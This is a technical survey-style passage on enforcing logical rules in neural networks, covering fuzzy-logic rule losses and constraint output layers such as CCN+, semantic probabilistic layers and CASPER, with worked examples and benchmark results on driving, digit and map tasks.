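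Long rules make this worse. One ROAD-R rule says that every agent must have a location or be a traffic light. The rule joins 14 labels with "or". If all 14 score 0.08, the detector outputs none of them at any sensible threshold and breaks the rule. Łukasiewicz logic adds the scores to get 1.12 and caps the total at 1, so it gives no penalty. Gödel logic gives the rule a truth value of 0.08, and product logic gives it 0.69.

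### Logic Tensor Networks and DL2

The methods so far handle rules about a fixed list of labels. Logic Tensor Networks, which Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016, extend fuzzy logic to first-order rules. They represent each object as a list of numbers and each property or relation as a function that returns a degree of truth. Training adjusts these functions to make the rules as true as possible over the data. To evaluate "for all" and "there exists", a program must combine the truth values of many objects. Semantic-based regularisation, a related method described in Giunchiglia and colleagues' survey of logical constraints, takes the average for "for all" and the maximum for "there exists". With an average, a rule that fails completely for one object in a thousand still has a truth value of 0.999.

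Comparisons between numbers also need a degree of truth. Ghosh, Mercier and colleagues (2018), in *Trusted Neural Networks for Safety-Constrained Autonomous Control*, attached a Logic Tensor Network to a model that steers a simulated car, with rules that the car must turn back towards the middle when near either edge of the track. To score "f(x) is at most c", they divided the excess over c by the range of possible values, squared the result and subtracted it from 1. An excess of a tenth of the range lowers the degree of truth by only 0.01.

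DL2, published in 2019 by Marc Fischer and colleagues, uses penalties instead of degrees of truth. The penalty for "v is at most c" is max(v − c, 0), which is zero exactly when the statement is true. DL2 adds the penalties of statements joined by "and" and multiplies those joined by "or". The traffic-light rule becomes "red is at most 0.5, or green is at most 0.5", with penalties of 0.3 and 0.1 and a product of 0.03. The method suits numerical rules. For the diabetes predictions, the penalty is the amount by which the six-year risk falls below the five-year risk, which is Abu-Mostafa's hint error without the square. Loss terms for physical laws work the same way, with a penalty that grows as the two sides of an equation move further apart. But Li and colleagues point out that multiplying penalties distorts their size, so that two violations of 0.1 joined by "or" give a penalty of only 0.01.

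### Setting the weight of the rules

The complete loss is

data loss + λ × rule loss

where the weight λ determines how much a violation matters beside an error on a labelled example. Suppose the light in the example really is red. The squared error then has a gradient of 2 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.4 on the red score, so the labels push red up. The semantic loss has a gradient of 1.15 and pushes it down. With λ = 1 the rule wins, and training at first lowers the score of the correct label. The two forces balance at λ = 0.35.

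This conflict is temporary. Once green has fallen to 0.1, the rule's gradient on red is only 0.11, and the gradient from the data loss outweighs it. Whether the conflict occurs also depends on the choice of data loss. Cross-entropy has a gradient of −1.25 on red, which outweighs the rule's gradient even at λ = 1, so a weight that suits one loss function can be wrong for another. A conflict is permanent when a label breaks the rule, as a correct "red and amber" label would in Oxford. The weight then determines whether the network follows the label or the rule.

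People usually choose λ by training with several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out examples. Ghosh and colleagues suggest a very high value when the rules must hold strictly. But such a high value may lead the network to ignore the data, because it can satisfy many rules perfectly that way, as the diabetes model that gives everyone a 5% risk does.

*Lagrange multipliers* let training set the weights. The developer restates the task as minimising the data loss while keeping the average violation vₖ of each rule k below a small tolerance ε. Each rule has its own multiplier λₖ, which starts at zero. Training alternates between changing the network's weights to lower the data loss plus Σ λₖvₖ, and updating every multiplier by

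λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + η(vₖ − ε))

where η is a step size. With a step size of 1, a tolerance of 0.01 and an average violation of 0.05, the multiplier rises by 0.04 at each update. It keeps rising until the violation drops to the tolerance, and can fall again afterwards. Rules that the network already obeys receive almost no weight, and stubborn ones receive more.

The tolerance matters because some losses never reach zero. The semantic loss stays above zero as long as any breach has a positive probability, so without a tolerance its multiplier would keep growing. Neural networks also lack the mathematical properties that make such schemes converge reliably on simpler problems. Yatin Nandwani and colleagues proposed a version for neural networks in 2019. When Li and colleagues tested two variants on three image classifiers, the share of outputs that satisfied the rule rose for two classifiers but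 fell for the third, from 63.0% to under 58%. The second method in the paper by Ghosh and colleagues also has a Lagrangian form, but they choose its λ by searching over fixed values instead of adjusting it during training.

### Learning from unlabelled examples

Developers can compute the rule loss on unlabelled examples because it depends only on the network's scores. Xu and colleagues tested this with the rule that each image belongs to exactly one class. If an image of a digit scores 0.5 for "3", 0.5 for "5" and zero for the rest, the probability of exactly one label is 0.5. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.82. The loss therefore pushes the network towards giving each unlabelled image one score near 1 and the rest near 0.

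On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a network trained on 100 labelled images was 78.46% accurate. Adding the semantic loss on the remaining images raised its accuracy to 98.38%. With 1,000 labels, accuracy rose from 94.26% to 98.78%, and with all the labels it hardly changed. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the semantic loss raised accuracy with 100 labels from 69.45% to 86.74%.

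These gains are large for such an uninformative rule. Most of the benefit probably comes from pushing the network towards confident answers, because a standard penalty on uncertainty, with no logic in it, reached 96.27% on MNIST with 100 labels. But the semantic loss also works for more informative rules, which have no such ready-made penalty.

### Comparing the logics on traffic signs and driving videos

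Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, in *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models* (2024), compared five logics for translating one rule about German traffic signs into a loss term. The rule required the probabilities of a group of related signs, such as all speed limits, to have a very high or very low sum. During training, they searched around each image for a small change that broke the rule and trained the network on the changed image. They used GradNorm to rebalance the loss terms as training went on, to make the comparison fair.

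Without the rule, the network classified 56.73% of signs correctly and satisfied the rule on 22.15%. Gödel logic raised rule satisfaction to 99.39%, compared with 90.06% for Yager logic, 84.12% for DL2, 79.76% for Reichenbach (which is based on the product) and 74.54% for Łukasiewicz. But accuracy fell to between 28.00% and 34.76%, with Gödel logic again the highest. In theory, Gödel logic should not have performed best, because an "and" should ideally become truer whenever either part does, and Gödel's minimum lacks this property.

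Satisfying a rule does not justify a drop of more than 20 points in accuracy, particularly as the network can satisfy this rule by being confident about the wrong group. Training on altered images may cause part of the drop, since it often lowers accuracy by itself. Flinkow and colleagues conclude that no logic is best for every task and that researchers should instead study which kinds of rule need which properties.

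The rules improved accuracy on driving videos when labels were scarce. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, trained the RCGRU detector on ROAD-R with all 243 rules and a fixed weight of 10. The standard calculation would have used too much memory because it builds an array with one entry for every combination of candidate box, rule and label. They estimated that a typical detector with 200 rules and 50 labels would need about 100 GiB for several such arrays, more than the largest graphics processor then available could hold. Since most rules mention only a few labels, they went through the labels one by one and updated only the rules that mention each label. Training then fitted on a 24 GiB processor, where the standard method could handle at most 40 rules.

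The table gives the f-mAP for different shares of the labelled training data.

| Loss | 10% | 20% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 24.49 | 26.81 | 31.56 | 33.57 | 33.39 |
| Gödel | 26.34 | 30.76 | 32.71 | 34.39 | 32.16 |
| Łukasiewicz | 26.24 | 29.13 | 34.07 | 33.89 | 34.42 |
| Product | 24.53 | 26.96 | 31.66 | 34.06 | 33.34 |

The largest gain, 3.95 points, came from Gödel logic with 20% of the labels. With all the labels, Gödel logic did worse than no rules, and only Łukasiewicz logic still helped. The ordinary detector did slightly better with 75% of the labels than with 100%, so differences of a few tenths of a point can arise from training itself rather than from the rules. Stoian and colleagues also reported each model at its best epoch on the validation data, which inflates every figure.

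Adding unlabelled videos at first did little. With 10% labelled and 10% unlabelled data, the Łukasiewicz detector fell from 26.24 to 25.48. The team then trained on labels alone for a while before introducing the rules and the unlabelled videos. After this warm-up, all three logics improved, and product logic, which had been the weakest in the table at that share, became the best at 27.24. The timing of the rule loss can evidently matter as much as the choice of logic. The warm-up plausibly helps because early scores are close to arbitrary, so a rule loss on unlabelled frames reinforces whichever label happens to score highest.

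### Violations that remain after training

A rule loss is only a soft constraint, and on ROAD-R it did not significantly reduce the number of predictions that broke the rules.

Xu and colleagues trained a network to find the shortest path across a 4-by-4 grid with some connections removed, using 1,600 examples split between training, validation and testing. The network decides separately for each connection whether it belongs to the path, and the rule is that the chosen connections must form a valid path between the two given points. Adding the semantic loss raised the share of outputs that were valid paths from 6.99% to 69.89%, so about 30% still broke the rule. The share of completely correct answers rose from 5.62% to 28.51%.

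In a second test, the network used a person's ranking of six kinds of sushi to predict their ranking of four others. Valid rankings rose from 2.72% to 55.28%, and completely correct ones from 1.01% to 13.59%.

A route planner would still be far too unreliable if 30% of its routes were impossible. The accuracy of the individual decisions also fell by about three points in both tests, from 85.91% to 83.14% for the paths and from 75.78% to 72.43% for the rankings. A developer who looked only at that measure would conclude that the rule had made the network worse, although the network now produced five times as many correct paths.

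### Satisfying a rule by denying its condition

An "if–then" rule is true whenever its "if" part is false. "A red light implies stop" holds when the car stops at a red light and also when there is no red light. Logicians call the second case *vacuous* satisfaction, and a rule loss can reward it.

Suppose a network gives "red light" a score of 0.9 and "stop" a score of 0.2. The rule fails only if the light is red and the car doesn't stop, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The probability that the rule holds is 0.28, and the semantic loss is 1.27. Its gradients are

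on "stop": −0.9 / 0.28 = −3.21

on "red light": 0.8 / 0.28 = 2.86

Training raises the score for "stop", as the developer intended, but it lowers the score for "red light" almost as strongly. A network that never reports a red light satisfies the rule on every image. With Łukasiewicz logic, training pushes the two scores equally hard. With Gödel logic, it changes only the "stop" score here, but if that score were 0.05, it would change only the "red light" score, because making the rule true would then take a smaller change to "red light" than to "stop".

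Li and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They removed the labels of all the sixes in MNIST and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it is a 9 when turned upside down. The table shows how networks trained with different losses performed. DeepProbLog, one of the methods they tested, connects a network's outputs to a probabilistic logic program.

| Training | Accuracy on all digits | Rule satisfied on sixes | Sixes recognised |
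|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.4% | 27.4% | 0% |
| Semantic loss | 85.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| DeepProbLog | 88.0% | 78.0% | 0% |
| Multipliers (two variants) | 89.2%, 89.3% | 44.2%, 63.1% | 0% |
| DL2 | 89.3% | 91.3% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues | 98.8% | 98.9% | 97.7% |

The network trained with the semantic loss satisfied the rule on 97% of the sixes but recognised none of them. It had learned not to classify an upside-down 6 as a 9. Someone who checked only rule satisfaction would have judged the training a success.

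Their remedy gives each way of satisfying a rule its own adjustable weight, which they call a dual variable. Suppose the rule accepts a "red light" score of at most 0.05 or a "stop" score of at least 0.95. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.2, the losses for these alternatives are 0.85 and 0.75. The loss for the rule is τ₁ × 0.85 + τ₂ × 0.75, where the weights τ₁ and τ₂ add up to 1 and start at one half each. Training gradually shifts weight to the alternative with the smaller loss, here "stop". Once τ₁ reaches zero, the rule no longer lowers the "red light" score. For statements joined by "and", weight shifts instead to the statement with the largest loss, so that training concentrates on the worst violation.

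The method also removes the need to choose λ by hand. It treats the size of the violations as a random quantity that should be zero and estimates its spread during training. The rule's influence grows as this spread shrinks, up to a fixed limit.

Training settles on whichever alternative gives the lower total loss, and nothing in the procedure identifies the intended one. In the digit task, the labelled nines probably kept the network reading many upside-down sixes as nines, so denying the rule's condition would have raised the loss. Without labels that support a rule's condition, training might well settle on denying it.

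The method also did well in other tests, with results averaged over five runs. Li and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten formulas in which two operators may not be adjacent, with labels for only 2% of the training data. Their method raised accuracy from 57.4% to 65.1% and rule satisfaction from 64.0% to 82.4%. DL2 raised accuracy to 62.9% but lowered rule satisfaction to 57.5%, so adding a rule loss can reduce compliance. In a task about distances in a network of points, where a detour must never be shorter than the direct distance, Li and colleagues' method cut the mean squared error from 8.90 to 7.09 and raised rule satisfaction from 43.9% to 69.0%.

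In 2026, Takemura and Inoue revisited the missing-six task and also addressed reasoning shortcuts, in which a network reaches correct answers through wrongly identified concepts. They argue that earlier losses let a network satisfy rules with values between true and false, without committing to either. Their method ties each network output to exactly one logical statement and encodes all the rules in a single matrix. They report that it significantly reduces both problems in experiments on digits.

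Developers can detect vacuous satisfaction with any loss by testing a rule only on inputs where its condition is known to be true. For the driving rule, they can take images labelled as containing a red light and count how often the network outputs both "red light" and "stop".

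## Guaranteeing the requirements with an output layer

A rule loss lowers the violation rate but seldom brings it to zero. In Xu and colleagues' test, about 30% of the routes still broke the rule after training. A constraint layer removes the remaining violations by making every output satisfy the rules. The correction step in ROAD-R did this too, but only after training. In the lecture slides *Deep Learning with Hard Logical Constraints*, Giunchiglia lists the network being "unaware" of the correction as a drawback. The layers described here can also run during training because they are differentiable.

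### Clamping scores one at a time

Hierarchical rules are the easiest to guarantee. If every shark is a fish, the "fish" score must be at least as high as the "shark" score. C-HMCNN, which Eleonora Giunchiglia and Thomas Lukasiewicz published in 2020, replaces the fish score with the larger of the two. If the scores are 0.7 for "shark" and 0.4 for "fish", the fish score becomes 0.7, so the network predicts "fish" whenever it predicts "shark", whatever the threshold.

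Giunchiglia points out that training through this maximum can raise the wrong score. Suppose an image shows a trout, and the network gives "fish" 0.1 and "shark" 0.3. The layer then outputs 0.3 for "fish", which it takes from the shark score. With cross-entropy, the "fish" label pushes the shark score up with a gradient of −1/0.3 = −3.33, while the missing "shark" label pushes it down with a gradient of only 1/0.7 = 1.43, so training raises the shark score on a picture of a trout. C-HMCNN avoids this by changing the loss so that, when "fish" is a correct label, the maximum includes only the fish score and the scores of kinds of fish that are also correct labels. Training then raises the fish score instead.

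For rules with "not", the layer caps a score instead of taking a maximum. "Not both red and green" becomes "if red, then not green", and the layer caps the green score at 1 minus the red score. In the traffic-light example, red has a score of 0.8 and green 0.6. The layer keeps red at 0.8 and lowers green to 0.2, so the detector reports a red light.

Unlike the guarantee for hierarchies, this one depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, scores of 0.8 and 0.2 still give both colours. At a threshold of 0.7, a rule that requires at least one of two labels can fail, because scores of 0.6 and 0.4 respect the layer's limits but neither reaches 0.7. Only 0.5 works for both kinds of rule, so a developer who tunes the threshold after adding the layer can lose the guarantee without noticing.

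In *CCN+*, Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues extended clamping to every rule that propositional logic can express. The developer orders the labels, and a program turns each rule into a limit on whichever of its labels comes last. Limits from different rules can clash. For example, the order might be "shark", "mammal", "fish", with the rules that every shark is a fish and no mammal is a fish. If "shark" is 0.9 and "mammal" is 0.8, then "fish" must be at least 0.9 and at most 0.2, which is impossible. The program prevents this by combining the two rules in advance into a third, that no shark is a mammal. The layer then caps "mammal" at 0.1 before it reaches "fish", which can then be 0.9.

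CCN+ also adapts the loss to the layer. Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues report better results than ordinary networks and the best earlier methods on 19 real data sets in which each example can have several labels, including one for autonomous driving.

### How the order of the labels changes the answer

If green comes before red in the traffic-light example, green keeps its 0.6 and the layer caps red at 0.4. The detector then reports a green light, although red had the higher score. The outputs from both orderings satisfy the rule, but at most one is right, and the order of two words in a configuration file decides which one the car receives.

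*Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) notes, in describing CCN+, that each order of the labels gives a different layer. It is sensible to put the labels that the network predicts most reliably first, since they then limit the less reliable ones. The ROAD-R corrections support this, as they never lowered accuracy when they accounted for the model's reliability on each label. The consequences of errors can matter too. Driving through a red light can kill someone, while stopping at a green one is a nuisance, which is a reason to put red first even if the two scores are equally reliable. No fixed order suits every image, though, because a label that is reliable on average will sometimes be wrong.

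### Linear inequalities on tabular data

Clamping also works for numbers. Suppose a model predicts a diabetes risk of 2.1% within five years and 2.0% within six. If the five-year risk comes first, the layer raises the six-year risk to 2.1%. If the six-year risk comes first, the layer lowers the five-year risk to 2.0%.

With more inequalities, a program again has to combine them in advance. Suppose the layer handles the risks in the order five, seven, six years, and the six-year risk must lie between the other two. If the model predicts 2.1% for five years and 2.0% for seven, no value for six years fits. The program therefore uses Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which pairs each lower limit on the six-year risk with each upper limit to derive inequalities that don't include the six-year risk. In this example, the new inequality requires the seven-year risk to be at least the five-year risk. The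 layer therefore raises the seven-year risk to 2.1% first, so that a value for six years fits. The number of inequalities can grow quickly, since ten lower and ten upper limits on one quantity produce up to a hundred new inequalities, which can multiply again at the next step.

Mihaela Stoian and colleagues introduced a layer of this kind in 2024 for networks that generate artificial rows of a table, such as patient records in which the highest blood pressure must not be below the lowest. DRL, a layer that Stoian and Giunchiglia published in 2025, also accepts inequalities joined by "or". Such rules can leave gaps between the allowed values. For example, if a dose must be zero or at least 5 units, a predicted dose of 1.5 should become 0 and one of 3.5 should become 5.

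*PiShield* (2024) provides layers for imposing requirements on neural networks built in PyTorch, a widely used library. According to *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), these layers guarantee that the requirements are met for any input.

### Renormalising over the admissible outputs

Clamping handles one score at a time and never compares whole outputs. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, assign a probability to every complete combination of labels, set the inadmissible ones to zero and rescale the others so that they again add up to 1. For an input x and a combination of labels y, the layer computes

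p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

where q is the probability before the rules apply, c is 1 if the combination obeys the rules and 0 if it doesn't, and Z is the sum of q × c over all combinations.

If the two scores for the traffic light are independent, the layer removes the outcome "both", which had a probability of 0.48, and divides the probabilities of the other outcomes by the remaining 0.52.

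| Output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| red and green | 0.48 | 0 |
| red only | 0.32 | 0.615 |
| green only | 0.12 | 0.231 |
| neither | 0.08 | 0.154 |

The layer then picks the most probable combination, "red only", without needing an order of labels. Its probability of 0.615 also keeps some of the doubt in the original scores, whereas clamping with red first reports red at 0.8 and green at 0.2, which looks like the output for a clearly visible red light.

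The semantic loss uses the same probability, 0.52, but here it affects training differently. If the light is red, the loss is −ln 0.615 = 0.49, with a gradient of −2.40 on the red score and 0.96 on the green score, so training raises red and lowers green. With the semantic loss, the rule pushed red down, against the label. This conflict cannot arise here because the layer has already removed the forbidden combination.

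As the red score approaches 1, the probability of "red only" also approaches 1, whatever the green score is. The network can therefore reach a perfect loss with raw scores that break the rule, such as 1.0 for red and 0.6 for green. A network trained with such a layer may always need the layer to satisfy the rule.

With independent scores, the network also cannot express that a box probably contains either a stopped car or a moving bus, but not a stopped bus. Ahmed and colleagues therefore let the network set the weights of a circuit of sums and products that can represent such connections. They compile the rules into a second circuit and multiply the two. If both have a suitable structure, computing Z takes time proportional to the size of the resulting circuit. They report that the layer never violated the rules and beat other neurosymbolic methods on hierarchies, path finding and preference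 rankings.

The paper lists six properties that such a layer should have and concludes that only its own layer has them all. One is efficiency, which it defines as a running time proportional to the size of the predictor and of the compiled rules. This definition leaves out the main difficulty, which is that the compiled rules can be enormous.

MultiplexNet, which Ahmed and colleagues compare with their layer, has the same problem. It gives the network a separate set of outputs for each way of satisfying the rules, along with weights for choosing among them. The rule "not both red and green" can be satisfied in two ways, "not red" and "not green". For the 214 forbidden pairs of ROAD-R, multiplying out the choices gives up to 2²¹⁴ combinations before any simplification. They call the method intractable for even moderately complex rules.

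A compiled circuit can serve as either a hard or a soft constraint. In *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies*, Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026) compile an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a field and how they can be related. In their example, only artists can influence artists, so a program that reads biographies must not report that a record label influenced a band. The renormalising layer makes this mistake impossible, while the semantic loss on the same circuit only discourages it, which is useful if the ontology is imprecise.

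### Projecting to a nearby admissible output

*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) again handles one quantity at a time, but each quantity can take many values, such as a digit from 0 to 9 or a cell on a map. CCN+ needs a separate yes-or-no label for each possible value, which makes the list of labels very long.

CASPER first compiles the rules, once, before training. It goes through the variables from last to first and does the following for each:

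1. It collects all the rules that mention the variable. Each one allows certain values of it unless some other part of the rule holds.
2. It looks for groups of these rules whose allowed values have nothing in common.
3. For each group, it adds a new rule that at least one of the other parts must hold, and then sets the variable aside.

In the shark example, one rule allows only "yes" for "fish" and the other allows only "no". The new rule is "not a shark, or not a mammal", which CCN+ also derives.

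When the network makes a prediction, CASPER goes through the variables from first to last. The values already chosen determine which values the next variable can take, and the compilation ensures that at least one is left. If the network's highest-scoring value is allowed, CASPER leaves that variable's scores unchanged. If not, it averages the score of the highest-scoring allowed value with all other scores that are at least as high, then sets these scores near the average, with the allowed value slightly ahead. Suppose the network gives yellow 0.3, red 0.5 and blue 0.2, and only yellow is allowed. The average of 0.3 and 0.5 is 0.4, so with a margin of 0.01, yellow gets 0.405, red gets 0.395 and blue stays at 0.2.

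This average is a shortcut for calculating the exact nearest point, which can leave some of the competing scores unchanged but requires sorting them. Konathala and colleagues prove that the shortcut always selects the same value as the exact calculation, so only the scores can differ. With sums of 256 digits, one pass through the training data took 62 seconds with the shortcut and 815 seconds with a general-purpose solver.

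CASPER chooses the nearest admissible value for each variable in turn, so the output as a whole may not be the nearest admissible one. In the traffic-light example, if red comes first, CASPER lowers green from 0.6 to just under 0.5. If green comes first, it lowers red from 0.8 to just under 0.5, a much larger change, and reports green. The order matters as much as it does in CCN+.

### Conflict width and the cost of compiling

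The cost of compiling depends on how tightly the rules tie the variables together. To measure this, draw a point for each variable and a line between any two that appear in the same rule. Then go through the variables from last to first, and each time join up all the earlier neighbours of the current variable, because the new rules may mention any of them together. The *conflict width* is the largest number of earlier neighbours that any variable ends up with. For r rules and n variables with at most k values each, Konathala and colleagues prove that compiling takes time of order

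(r + n) × kʷ⁺¹

where w is the conflict width. The time limit is linear in the number of rules but exponential in the width.

If each variable shares rules only with the one before it, w is 1 and the last factor is k². In Sudoku, every cell shares a row, column or box with 20 others, so the last cell in any order has 20 earlier neighbours and the factor is at least 9²¹, or about 10²⁰. The width also depends on the order of the variables. If twenty species each share a rule with "fish" and with nothing else, the width is 1 with "fish" first and 20 with "fish" last. The order that needs the least computation may not be the most accurate.

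Developers can also reduce the width by describing the problem differently. If the rules for a route across a map describe which neighbouring cells belong to the route, the width grows with the side length of the map. Konathala and colleagues instead describe the route as a list of cells, one for each step, with each cell next to the one before. The width is then 1 for a map of any size, but the same cell can appear twice in the list, so a program has to cut out the loops afterwards.

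Even this description took 32.1 hours to compile for a 30×30 map and produced a 2.8 GB file. The team then removed, for each step, all cells that a route could not have reached by then or from which it could no longer arrive in time. If the map is coloured like a chessboard, every move changes the colour of the cell, so they could also remove half of the remaining cells at each step. Compiling then took 16 minutes. Limiting routes to 80 steps reduced this to nine seconds, but that limit is the length of the longest of the best routes in the data set, and a new map might need a longer one.

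Konathala and colleagues claim that CASPER needs no problem-specific engineering beyond stating the constraints. This is true of the layer, but stating the constraints in a form that compiles took considerable skill here.

### Results on maps

In the main test, a network looks at an image of a map from the game *Warcraft II* and predicts the route with the lowest total weight from the top left corner to the bottom right. The team trained on 10,000 maps, tested on 1,000 and repeated each run with five random seeds. They stopped any method that needed more than five seconds per training example. A route is valid if it connects the two corners, and optimal if no route has a lower total weight.

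Of the six competitors, DeepProbLog, CCN+ and SPL (the renormalising layer) apply the rules exactly. The other three approximate the rules. Scallop keeps only the most probable proofs that a rule holds, DeepSoftLog allows inexact matches between symbols, and CTSketch replaces the rule with a compressed table.

| Method | Valid, 12×12 | Optimal, 12×12 | Valid, 30×30 | Optimal, 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
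| Plain network | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepProbLog | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| SPL | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| CCN+ | 100% | 74.2% | timed out | timed out |
| Scallop | 66.1% | 63.6% | timed out | timed out |
| DeepSoftLog | 68.3% | 65.1% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| CTSketch | 62.8% | 60.4% | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| CASPER | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |
| CASPER in training only | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
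| CASPER at inference only | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |

On the large map, CASPER raised the share of valid routes from 6.4% to 100%. Only about one route in eight was optimal, but 40.5% of all its routes cost at most 10% more than the best route, compared with 6.1% for the plain network.

The last two rows show that adding CASPER only at inference gave almost the full gain, while training with CASPER and then removing it left the network slightly worse than the plain one on the small map. A developer can therefore add the layer to a finished network without retraining, at least for a task like this. The result also suggests that training with a layer does not teach a network the rules, although other layers and tasks might behave differently.

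A correction helps more when the raw output is closer to being right. On the small map, 37.5% of the plain network's routes were invalid, and adding CASPER at inference made roughly half of those optimal. On the large map, CASPER made only about one in fifteen of the invalid routes optimal. The plain network got 97.5% of the individual connections right on that map, but one wrong connection is enough to make a route invalid.

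A constraint layer can't supply information that the network's scores don't contain, and Konathala and colleagues conclude that the network's reading of the large maps is the bottleneck. In a separate experiment, they searched the scores exhaustively for the best route that goes only right and down, and found an optimal route just 6.3% of the time.

Ahmed and colleagues had run SPL on *Warcraft* maps themselves, so its timeouts here also reflect the time limit and the step-by-step description of the route that most of the methods shared. The team running the comparison excluded systems in which the network predicts only the cost of each tile and an ordinary shortest-path program finds the route. Those routes are always valid too, but the team excluded the systems because the program, not the network, chooses the route.

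### Results on digit sums and Sudoku

In the digit-sum task, a network reads handwritten digits and outputs the digits and their total, which must agree with each other. All three exact competitors, DeepProbLog, SPL and CCN+, were about 97% accurate with two digits but timed out at 16. Scallop and DeepSoftLog timed out at 64. The table gives the share of correct totals for the methods that finished every size, including A-NeSI, which trains a second network to approximate the probability calculation. The last column gives the chance that a classifier with 99.5% accuracy on each digit would read all of them correctly.

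| Digits | CASPER | CTSketch | A-NeSI | All digits right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.9% | 95.0% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| 16 | 84.5% | 82.4% | 27.8% | 92.3% |
| 64 | 52.9% | 51.7% | 12.9% | 72.6% |
| 256 | 11.8% | 8.4% | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| 1,024 | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.6% |

With 1,024 digits, every CASPER output is admissible, but fewer than one in 40 of its totals are correct. All three methods score higher than the figure in the last column at this length because errors in the digits can cancel out.

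Without the layer, the network's totals for 16 digits were right only 4.3% of the time. Using the layer at inference raised this to 84.0%. The network read 98.9% of the digits correctly, so if its errors were independent, it would read all 16 correctly about 84% of the time (0.989¹⁶ ≈ 0.84). The rule allows only one total once the digits are fixed, so the layer seems to have achieved what plain addition would have. CTSketch adds the digits with ordinary arithmetic and is nearly as accurate.

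DeepSoftLog was more accurate than CASPER at adding two 100-digit numbers digit by digit. It got 28.0% of the answers right, while CASPER got 13.8% and CTSketch 8.5%. With 256-digit numbers, DeepSoftLog timed out, CASPER got 0.6% right and CTSketch got none right.

In the Sudoku test, one network read the handwritten clues, a second filled in the board, a third blanked out doubtful cells, and a conventional logic program written in Prolog filled in the blanks. Compiling the rules for a whole board was infeasible, so CASPER enforced them separately for each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. The guarantee therefore covers each group only on its own. Every cell belongs to three groups, so correcting one group can break the rules in another.

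The Prolog program, an exact solver run at the end of the process, removed most of CASPER's lead over CTSketch. Before it ran, 66.0% of the boards were correct with CASPER, 25.2% with CTSketch and 18.9% with A-NeSI. After it ran, the figures were 84.7%, 81.0% and 70.0%. The pattern was similar when a fine-tuned language model, Qwen2.5-14B, replaced the second network. CASPER then scored 65.3% and CTSketch 25.4% before the program ran, and 81.8% and 80.0% after it.

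### Gradients lost in the layer

A layer that overrides a score can also remove that score's training signal. When clamping caps the green score at 1 minus the red score, the output for green depends only on red. A small change to the original green score doesn't change the output, so its gradient is zero.

In CASPER, averaging causes a similar loss. Suppose the light is green, but red comes first and CASPER moves the scores for green from 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no" to about 0.5 each. Training on the correct label should raise "yes" relative to "no". But both outputs come from the same average, so both original scores receive the same gradient. Because the two scores must add up to 1, pushing them up equally changes nothing, and the network learns nothing about green from this example. It can still learn from the red score, which CASPER left unchanged.

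Konathala and colleagues add a penalty on the squared distance between the scores before and after the layer. This restores a gradient, but the gradient comes from the rule, not the label. In the example, it lowers the score for green even though the light is green. On average, the penalty still seems to help a little. It raised the share of optimal routes from 77.5% to 78.7% on the small map and from 11.0% to 12.1% on the large one, though results on the large map varied by more than a percentage point between runs.

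### False rules and legal errors

A constraint layer enforces a false rule, such as the ROAD-R ban on lights that are both red and amber, as reliably as a true one. Even if annotators correctly labelled such a light as both, a clamping layer would still prevent the two scores from exceeding 0.5 together. Cross-entropy would then be lowest with both scores at 0.5, so training would make the detector as uncertain as possible about two lamps that are plainly lit. Renormalising would at least expose the problem, because it would give the correct combination a probability of zero, making the loss infinite.

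An output layer can hide a network's errors even when the rules are true. Konathala and colleagues warn that people may overlook wrong outputs that satisfy every constraint, because all the outputs look valid. For example, a system that recommends medicines must never recommend two that are dangerous together. If the network gives both a high score, the layer drops one, which may be the one the patient needs. The doctor sees a list with no conflict and doesn't see that both medicines scored highly, which was a sign that something was wrong.

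With a constraint layer, the violation rate is always zero, so it gives no information about the network. Developers can instead use the *correction rate*, the share of outputs that the layer had to change, as a warning sign. If a layer were added to the plain network for the 30×30 maps, it would correct about 94% of the routes, but users would see only valid ones. Developers should therefore store the scores from both before and after the layer. The correction rate needs no labels, so operators can also track it once the system is in use. A sudden rise suggests that the incoming data have changed.

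## Building monotonicity and physical laws into a network

A constraint layer corrects outputs that the network has already computed. For some kinds of knowledge, developers can instead choose an architecture that satisfies the rule whatever the weights are. This works well for symmetries and for shapes, such as a curve that never falls. Physical laws are harder to build in because most are equations about rates of change, so developers usually penalize violations in the loss.

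### A risk curve that cannot fall

The diabetes models could produce falling risk curves because nothing tied one year's prediction to the next. A network can avoid this by predicting how much the risk increases each year. Its last layer computes a number z for each year, and the function ln(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive, converts z into that year's increase. The predicted risk is the running sum of these increases, so it cannot fall over time for any patient, however unusual. With increases of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points, the risks after one, two and three years are 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.6%.

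This structure can represent almost any admissible curve, though it can only approximate a completely flat stretch because the increments are never exactly zero. An error in the three-year risk also produces a gradient for all three increments, so every prediction keeps its training signal, which a clamping layer can remove.

But the running sum can exceed 100%. To prevent this, the network can predict the chance pᵢ that someone who is still healthy falls ill in year i. The risk after n years is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which never falls and never exceeds 1.

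### Monotone networks and lattices

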